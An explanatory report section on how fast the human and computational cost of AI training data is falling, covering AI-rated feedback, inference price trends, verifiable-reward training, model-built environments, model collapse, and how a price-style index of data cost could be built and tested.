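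Models also began to replace people in rating answers. In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the model that writes the answers. In 2022, Anthropic had a model make the choices about harmfulness, guided by a short list of written principles, while people continued to judge helpfulness. Writing the list takes the same work however many comparisons the model makes. A year later, researchers at Google compared AI and human ratings for training a model to summarise text. People preferred the summaries from the model trained with AI ratings to the starting model's 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the model trained with human ratings. When people compared the two trained models' summaries directly, they had no preference. The researchers estimated that the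 AI ratings were more than ten times cheaper.

### The falling price of running a model

A developer gets each of these savings only once, when it switches from human annotators to a model. After that, the cost can fall further only if models get cheaper.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the cost of a fixed test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price then on offer. Counting tokens matters because newer models often write much longer answers, so a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper answer. They then fitted

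ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ · t

where s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main fit leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.4 to 11.5. It fell 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on programming, where the interval of 0.7 to 32 includes no fall. To find out how much of this came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and host, because competition leaves little profit in their prices. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they found that the cost fell about threefold a year. Part of the remaining decline came from shrinking profit margins, which can't continue indefinitely.

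Later estimates differ widely. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that prices have fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 across five tests of mathematics, science and games. A summary of that report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

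Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell by only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's index covers the list prices per token of all models on sale, adjusted for ability, while Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price tiers and estimated a halving time for each by fitting an exponential curve. The curves explain only 19 percent of the variation among the cheapest models and 31 percent among mid-priced ones, and they don't fit the most expensive models at all. Sorting by price also hides some of the decline, because a model that becomes cheap enough moves to another tier.

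| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, five tests | 13-fold | 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Graduate-level science | 5.3-fold | 5 months |
| Du | Cheapest tier, per token | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Zhu | All models on sale, per token, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
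| Du | Middle tier, per token | 1.6-fold | 19 months |

Someone producing data would pick the cheapest model that does the job, so the first three rows are closer to what synthetic data costs. They may still exaggerate the fall. Developers train many cheap models on the output of larger ones, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task and could not establish one, but this is weak evidence against Roodman's figure because the token counts all date from the summer of 2026 and cover few of the cheapest models.

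The decline isn't steady, either. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so the halving time grows from two months to more than five. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed for a long stretch and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. In Zhu's index, half of the total decline happened in two months, with no decline in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI earlier estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

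Buyers' actual spending per token has also fallen recently. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that one index of this spending dropped 54 percent between late May and October 2026. But the index also falls when customers switch to weaker models, so it doesn't measure the price of a fixed level of ability.

These rates apply to abilities that models already have. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models got larger and reasoned for longer. A developer who needs the newest model to produce examples may therefore pay more per example each year.

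### Answers that a program can check

A model that writes its own training examples needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often do this. People supply a problem with its final answer, or with tests that correct code must pass, and the model produces the solutions.

In the version used by DeepSeek, the model attempts each problem several times. The checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes an attempt more likely or less likely in proportion to

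(r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to write out a solution, and new attempts at the same problem can keep serving as training data as long as the model solves it only some of the time.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is a pretrained model that DeepSeek trained further with such rewards, without first showing it any worked solutions. During this training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek first trained R1, the released version, on several thousand examples of readable reasoning.

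A few months later, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen series on a single problem. Its score on 500 test problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems, an apparent 1,200-fold gain in data efficiency. But most of the increase in score came from learning to present the answer in the expected format, and only 8.6 percentage points remained after the researchers corrected for this.

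Rulin Shao and colleagues then trained a larger Qwen model with rewards assigned at random. Its score on the same test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Shao and colleagues noticed that it often reasoned by writing code, which worked well for it, and that training made this more common even with random rewards. Models from other developers gained little or nothing from random rewards. Another group found that Qwen models could often complete the test problems word for word after seeing the first part, which suggests that the problems were in their pretraining text.

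The single problem brought out an ability that the model had acquired by pretraining on a huge amount of text, so the result is little evidence of how many examples a model needs to learn mathematics in the first place. It also doesn't extend to abilities that pretraining didn't provide. R1-Zero's success has the same limitation to some extent, since its starting model could already solve some of the competition problems.

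### Environments built by models

Once a program can check the answers, the main human work left is making the problems and checkers. Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to automate this too. If they succeed, models could make the kind of task that labs pay people $200 to $2,000 to create.

*ReSyn* (2026) gave a model a few keywords and had it write a training environment made of two programs, one that generates puzzles and one that checks solutions. A generator can produce any number of puzzles, but new kinds of puzzle are more useful for training than more puzzles of the same kind. Spreading a fixed number of puzzles over more environments substantially improved the trained model. *EnvScaler* (2026) applied a similar idea to tasks in which a model uses software tools, and produced 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios.

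A task is useless if nobody can complete it, so *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) has a model write a program along with each task. The program first simulates the required steps on a copy of a website to confirm that the task is possible. It then returns information for an automatic judge, such as a name that the final result has to include.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6 percent of the tasks in unchecked model-built web environments could be carried out. On the other tasks, the model being trained fails whatever it does, so the training treats sensible actions as mistakes. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed faults that blocked a task partway through, and a single review by another model also left many of these faults in place. Training on environments that had passed a more thorough check worked better.

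Tasks can also be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) points out that when a model writes a task in one go, the difficulty is often only in the wording, and models of similar ability can solve it. *SCALECUA* (2026) makes harder tasks by combining several that a model has already solved, such as separate edits to the same spreadsheet. It generated more than 24,000 computer tasks with automatic checks, but only about 3,000 qualified as high-quality tasks for reinforcement learning.

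Much of the raw material still comes from people. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that start from programming contests, biomedical datasets, or collections of existing software tools. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a recent model. For some programming tasks, a language model read a finished code change and wrote a request that the change would fulfill, leaving out details that would give away the solution. Xiaomi's team also reviewed the tests for gaps and overly strict checks, and tried to cheat the graders before training began.

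The human time per usable task can be written as

d/n + v/q

where d is the time people spend building the system, n is the number of usable tasks it produces, v is the time they spend checking each candidate, and q is the share of candidates that pass. Suppose that a team spends 1,000 hours building a system that yields 3,000 usable tasks, and that people check every candidate for six minutes. If one in eight passes, each usable task takes 20 minutes of design and 48 minutes of checking. Labelling ImageNet was expensive for the same reason, since workers had to look at about 11 pictures for each one they kept. A larger n reduces only the first term. To reduce the second, developers have to automate the checking or generate fewer bad tasks.

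### Training on a model's own output

Synthetic data could also become less useful as more of it goes into training. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Each generation predicted real text less well than the one before, a decline they called "model collapse". Rare words and facts disappeared first, because each model's output contained fewer of them than the text it was trained on, and the next model then learned that they were even rarer. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

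Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They analysed a simple case, linear regression, in which one can calculate the error exactly. Let s be the error after training on real data alone. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, the error after n generations is n · s, which grows without limit. If the new data is instead added to all the earlier data, each generation's contribution shrinks with the square of its number, and the error stays below

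s · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64 · s.

Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text in each round. Mixing in real data therefore seems to prevent collapse, but it doesn't make the synthetic data valuable. In Gerstgrasser's formula, the error is higher with added synthetic data than with real data alone, and each round of training takes more computation because the pool of data grows.

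A model can produce training data better than its usual output if a program checks its answers. For example, if the model solves a problem correctly in 1 of 16 attempts, the program can pick out the correct solution. The next model can learn from solutions selected this way and surpass the first. This works only for answers that a program can check, which includes much of mathematics and programming but little of legal advice or teaching.

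For other subjects, a developer usually needs a stronger model to act as the teacher. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, compared with 47.0 percent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error. Companies that are catching up can get most of their data this way, but the company with the best model has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to rely on automatic checks or pay people.

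### The floor set by human work

Even when a model does most of the work, an example has two costs that behave differently over time. If h is the cost of the human work, k is the initial cost of the computation, and τ is the halving time of the price of computation at fixed quality, the cost of an example after t years is

c(t) = h + k · 2^(−t/τ).

Suppose that an example needs $1 of human work and $9 of computation, and that the price of the computation halves every year:

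| Year | Computation | Human work | Total | Fall over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 | |
| 1 | $4.50 | $1.00 | $5.50 | 45% |
| 2 | $2.25 | $1.00 | $3.25 | 41% |
| 3 | $1.13 | $1.00 | $2.13 | 35% |
| 5 | $0.28 | $1.00 | $1.28 | 18% |
| 10 | $0.01 | $1.00 | $1.01 | 1% |

The total never falls below $1. For the first two years it looks much like an exponential, and someone who fitted a curve to those years would predict a cost of about 34 cents in year 6, when the real figure is $1.14. Taking the derivative of c(t) shows why the decline slows:

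yearly rate of decline = (ln 2 / τ) × computation's share of the total cost

At the start, computation makes up 90 percent of the cost, so the total cost falls almost as fast as the price of computation. Computation's share drops to 53 percent after three years and to less than 1 percent after ten.

Cheaper models only bring the cost down to this floor sooner. Human work makes up half of the cost after τ · log₂(k/h) years, which is 3.2 years in this example. It would take ten months with Roodman's halving time of about three months, and more than four years with Zhu's of 16 months. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly expected the cost of finished work done with AI to fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score, because the work also needs retries, checks and a person's approval.

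The floor can change. In *Unnatural Instructions*, h was a tiny fraction of a cent because an hour of work was spread over tens of thousands of examples. Producing more examples from the same 15 seeds would have lowered h further, but with diminishing benefits. Test scores in the paper rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each equal improvement required multiplying that number by the same factor. The *ReSyn* experiment suggests that new kinds of tasks help more, but h rises again if people have to design or check each new kind. It also depends on wages, and people who can check tasks that are difficult for a strong model are usually expensive.

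Falling model prices do not reduce the human hours spent per example, because k covers computation and only h covers labour. Replacing an annotator with a model cuts those hours sharply at first, but afterwards they fall only if people find ways to design and check more examples in the same time. The price of running a model does not predict how fast that happens.

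## How an index of data cost would be built and tested

No measurement so far covers all the human effort needed to produce a given capability. Dorner counted samples but not working hours, and suppliers' price lists don't include the number of examples a buyer needs for a given result. A research group could measure both the number of examples needed and the hours spent producing them by repeating the same experiment every year.

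### Fixed abilities and hidden tests

The group would first choose perhaps five abilities that depend on different kinds of data, such as transcribing speech, finding faults in photographs of machine parts, repairing programs, answering questions about tax law, and folding laundry with a robot arm. It would need several because rates of progress differ so much between tasks. For each ability, the group would fix two or three score levels in advance, much like Dorner's thresholds, because the savings can differ between levels.

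The test items have to stay unpublished. A model that has already seen the test, as some Qwen models probably have, appears to need almost no training data. The group could write enough items for ten years, use a randomly chosen tenth each year, and then retire that tenth. Models that run only on a company's servers pose a problem, because testing them means sending the items to that company.

Each year the group would look for the least human effort needed to reach each level. It would take the most promising published methods, train them on increasing amounts of human-made data, and record how many hours of human work it took for the score to reach the level. To guard against lucky results, it would repeat every run from different random starting values and use the median. Methods from different years also need the same amount of tuning, as results with the Atari agent Rainbow showed.

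### Counting the hours

The total for each ability and level has five parts:

hours = writing + labelling + checking + grader design + curation

Each part includes work on material that the group later throws away. This was most of the work on ImageNet. Labels that guide the design also count, even if the model never trains on them. Research into the training method doesn't count, because it isn't data work and it benefits every ability at once.

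The index needs a rule for counting the hours spent on data that is used more than once. Suppose a team spends 1,000 hours building a copy of an office program and uses it to train ten abilities. An equal split, which seems fair, assigns 100 hours to each ability. That figure falls to 50 if someone uses the copy to train ten more abilities, even though building it still took 1,000 hours.

Data inherited through another model is even harder to account for. When a model writes training examples, they depend on the human work that went into that model, and there is no obvious way to divide that work among the model's later uses. The group could avoid this problem by publishing two series. An open series would treat existing models and public data as free and count only new hours of work, which are what a newcomer has to pay for. A frozen series would require every method to start from the same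 older model and public data, so that all later work would be counted. If only the open series fell, the savings would be coming from work that people had already done for other purposes, such as writing the captions that CLIP learned from.

### Computation

A developer can often replace human work with computation, so a count of hours shows little unless the amount of computation is also known. Suppose a task takes 1,000 hours of work with one unit of computation and 600 hours with ten units. If a group measured 1,000 hours one year and 600 the next, the entire drop might be due to using ten times as much computation.

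The simplest solution is to fix the number of operations allowed each year. With a fixed dollar budget, the index would measure something different, because cheaper chips would reduce the hours even if methods did not improve. Publishing the whole trade-off curve, with the fewest hours needed at each of several computing budgets, is more informative. Better methods move the curve down. If a new method saves hours at large budgets but needs more at small ones, the curves cross, and the group has to report a separate rate for each budget.

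### When the product changes

If the abilities are fixed, the group doesn't have to decide whether a rubric contains more data than a label. It has to decide that only if it also wants to track the unit cost of data, because the examples on the market keep changing. A related problem arises when an ability becomes trivial and the group has to replace it.

Statisticians who compile consumer price indexes routinely deal with changes in quality. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter of the handbook they use, treats a change in quality as a change in quantity. If a detergent becomes more concentrated and the packet costs the same, buyers get more washes for their money, so the price has effectively fallen.

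The most direct method is to compare matched models, which are exactly the same product in both periods. For training data, the product could be a box drawn around a pedestrian in a street photograph, with the same instructions and permitted error rate. If the time per box falls from 40 seconds to 30, the unit cost has fallen by a quarter.

Matching fails when a kind of data disappears from the market, because the sample then includes only the kinds still sold. The error is the share of products that vanished multiplied by the difference between their change in cost and everyone else's. Suppose an index covers four kinds of label. Three take as long to make as last year, and buyers stop ordering the fourth because a model now does nine tenths of the work. The matched index doesn't move, although the average cost has fallen by 22.5 percent. Data often leaves the market because models have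 made it cheap, so matching would tend to miss the largest savings. *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* describes the same bias for personal computers. PC models that leave the market tend to be losing value, and a matched index stayed almost flat while one that corrected for this fell sharply.

Chain-linking lets a price series continue when products are replaced. If the old and new products are on sale in the same period, statisticians treat the ratio of their prices as a measure of the difference in quality. They track the old product's price up to that period and the new one's afterwards, then multiply the successive price changes together.

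This can go wrong if prices are unusual at the changeover. In an example from the IMF, a product costs 25 until October and 20 in a November clearance sale, and its successor appears in December at 30. The two never overlap, so the statistician estimates from the prices of other products that the successor would have cost 29.2 in November. The chain is then

20/25 × 30/29.2 = 0.82,

a fall of 18 percent. It includes the clearance discount but leaves out any rise in price that came with the new model. The IMF advises against this method for products with a rapid turnover.

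Counting hours of work instead of money keeps clearance sales from distorting the index, since a discount doesn't make anyone work faster. But hours are a worse guide to quality than prices. A buyer who pays ten times as much for a product presumably expects more from it, while a task that takes ten times as long to make may not be ten times as useful for training.

Chain-linking also allows the group to replace old abilities with new ones. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built an index of AI performance from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. It is built much like a stock market index, so it can continue as benchmarks are added and dropped. Their index rises when scores improve and also when researchers introduce a new benchmark. An index of data cost shouldn't move just because an ability is added, so the group would have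 to measure the new ability for two years and count only the change from the first year to the second.

Hedonic regression is the usual method when products change too fast to match. It treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates what each one adds to the price. For data measured in hours, the equation would be

ln(hours) = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + δ_t.

Each z is a characteristic of the example, such as its length, whether a second person checked it, or whether it comes with an automatic grader. The b coefficients estimate how much work each characteristic adds. The term δ_t is the change since the first year after accounting for these characteristics, so e^δ_t is the index. The index can be computed even if no product exists in both the first year and year t.

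However, if all the old examples lack graders and all the new ones have them, the regression can't separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the year. The coefficients can also go out of date. The IMF's *Quality Change and Hedonics* explains that they reflect both what buyers want and what producers can make. Buyers of training data want different things as models improve. A worked algebra solution has the same length and checks as it did five years ago, but a current model may learn nothing from it.

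A research group can estimate what an old labelling task would cost today by hiring twenty people to repeat it with current tools and timing them. Price collectors can't do the same for a 1990 television, because nobody will reopen a factory to find out what it would cost now.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A group tracks how much human work it takes to train a model to repair faulty spreadsheets, using the same starting model and amount of computation each year. In year 1, suppliers sell only demonstrations, each of which shows a person repairing one spreadsheet. In year 2 they also sell tasks with automatic graders, and by year 3 they have stopped selling demonstrations.

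| Year | Product | Hours per example | Examples needed for a 60% score | Examples needed for an 80% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstration | 1.0 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | Demonstration | 1.1 | 800 | 4,800 |
| 2 | Graded task | 6.0 | 200 | 480 |
| 3 | Graded task | 6.6 | 160 | 384 |

The unit cost in year 3 depends on how the group adjusts for quality:

| Adjustment | Hours per unit of data in year 3 (year 1 = 1) |
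|---|---|
| None | 6.60 |
| Chain-linking through year 2 | 1.21 |
| Hedonic regression on whether there is a grader | 1.21 |
| Training value at a 60% score | 1.65 |
| Training value at an 80% score | 0.66 |

Chain-linking combines a 10 percent rise for demonstrations with a 10 percent rise for graded tasks. The regression gives the same result because only year 2 has both products, so it attributes the whole difference between them in that year to the grader. The last two rows use the number of examples needed in year 2. A graded task replaces four demonstrations at the 60 percent score level and ten at the 80 percent level, so dividing 6.6 hours by these numbers gives 1.65 or 0.66 hours per demonstration replaced. The unit cost rises under four of the adjustments and falls under the fifth. The two adjustments that use training value differ only because they use different score levels.

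Total hours avoid most of this. The least effort for an 80 percent score falls from 6,000 hours to 2,880 and then 2,534. For a 60 percent score, it falls from 1,000 hours to 880 with demonstrations, then rises to 1,056 only because demonstrations are no longer on sale. If the group needed 640 demonstrations and made them itself at 1.21 hours each, the total would be 774 hours.

The group would combine the two levels by taking the geometric mean of the changes, the average that the IMF's chapter uses. This gives a fall of 43 percent over two years with the homemade demonstrations and 33 percent without them. A geometric mean is zero if any part is zero, which is another reason to count design and testing work even when the training itself needs no labels.

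### Testing for a steady rate

In this example, the hours for an 80 percent score fell by 52 percent in one year and 12 percent in the next, so the average of 35 percent a year describes neither year. A steady exponential decline would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line flattens out, the hours may be approaching a minimum, while a sudden drop suggests a single invention. With only a few points, though, almost any falling series can look fairly straight.

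It is harder to pass a test on later years. The group would fit the trend to the early years only, forecast the rest and compare the forecasts with what happened. To judge whether a miss is large, it needs error bars, which Farmer and Lafond derived by treating progress as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is that year's surprise. Surprises are permanent, so a forecast starts from the latest cost instead of from a line through all the past ones. If K is the typical size of a surprise, m is the number of past yearly changes and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

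K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future surprises and the τ²/m term from the error in estimating μ.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version implies, because good years tend to follow good years. Forecasts also improved when they used up to 16 years of past data instead of four. The older data would have been misleading if the underlying rates had changed often, so a group could use the same comparison to test whether its own index changes at a steady rate.

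Forecasts from a new index would have very wide error bars. The costs of technologies that improve faster also deviate more from their trend. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K, the standard deviation of these yearly deviations in log cost, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If the cost of data halved every 18 months, the rate would be 0.46 and K about 0.37, and the central forecast would be a tenfold fall over five years. The 95 percent interval would run from a 260-fold fall to a 2.6-fold rise if the forecast used five past yearly changes, and from a 70-fold fall to a 1.4-fold fall if it used twenty. Allowing for runs of good years would widen both intervals.

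Atari agents still use nearly 50 times as much play as they would if the amount had kept halving every 11 months after EfficientZero. But by the same calculation, a forecast based on six years of past data has a 95 percent interval that extends about 100-fold in each direction. The slowdown therefore doesn't rule out a constant underlying rate, and the earlier run of good results can't have established that the rate was constant.

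### Time or experience

Moore's law makes cost depend on the date. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed in 1936 that it depends on experience, meaning the total number of units produced so far:

Moore: cost = B · e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B · x^(−w)

In these formulas, m is the yearly rate of decline in cost, x is cumulative output and w determines how much the cost falls with each doubling of that output. If Moore's law holds for training data, a developer can wait for data to get cheaper. Under Wright's law, waiting helps only if somebody keeps producing data, and a large buyer can bring the cost down faster by ordering more.

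Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each past date, they fitted every formula to the years before it and forecast the years after. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years. A formula that combined time and cumulative output fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A model that explains a short series of data costs with several causes at once may have the same problem.

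The two laws did almost equally well because output usually grows exponentially too. If x = A · e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

cost = B · A^(−w) · e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with m = w · g. When Nagy and colleagues estimated w separately for each technology, it came out close to m/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, showed that Wright's law can forecast clearly better only if the growth of output fluctuates a lot, which it rarely does.

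The Second World War was an exception, because American arms production rose sharply and then collapsed for military reasons, so experience did not grow steadily with time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped steeply, while the labour hours per car continued to fall. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) analysed 152 monthly series of labour productivity and the costs of more than 500 products. They attributed about half of the decline in costs to experience and half to the passage of time, with large differences between products.

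Purchases of training data have been growing rapidly, so the two laws would be hard to separate in an index of data cost. The group building the index could compare kinds of data whose output grew at different speeds over the same years, or look for cases where output stopped suddenly, such as when a supplier lost its main customer. It would also have to choose a measure of output other than the number of examples, since what counts as one example varies.

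Neither law can hold indefinitely for work that physically requires a minimum amount of time, such as recording robot demonstrations. The collections that robotics companies reported grew by nearly five doublings between 2024 and late 2025. If each doubling had cut the paid time per usable hour of recording by 20 percent, a starting figure of two hours would have fallen to about 42 minutes, which is less than the hour the recording takes.

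### Public and private records

Outsiders can already measure the number of examples needed for many tasks. Records of the hours are much scarcer.

| What the index needs | Public records | Records that companies hold |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for a fixed score | Code, corpora and training curves for games, image recognition and small language models | Results for the data used in post-training leading models |
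| Hours per example | ImageNet's vote counts and a few timed experiments | Annotators' time records for each kind of task |
| Rejected work | Pass rates in some research papers | Suppliers' rejections and corrections |
| Prices | Job advertisements, interviews and press reports | Contracts and invoices |
| Training value of a purchase | Experiments on public corpora | Buyers' tests with and without each supplier's data |

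Even for computation, which is better documented than data, published estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could set off self-sustaining acceleration. Knowing the rate of efficiency improvement would resolve 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve 24 percent.

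Companies would lose little by releasing old records. For an ability that every current model has, a supplier could publish the hours spent on each step and the number of accepted examples, and a buyer could publish the score before and after training. Without such records, a group can start a series by timing its own annotators, but it can't easily extend it to earlier years. Researchers can still train a 2019 network with code and data from 2019, but they can find out how many hours of work went into that data only if somebody recorded them at the time.
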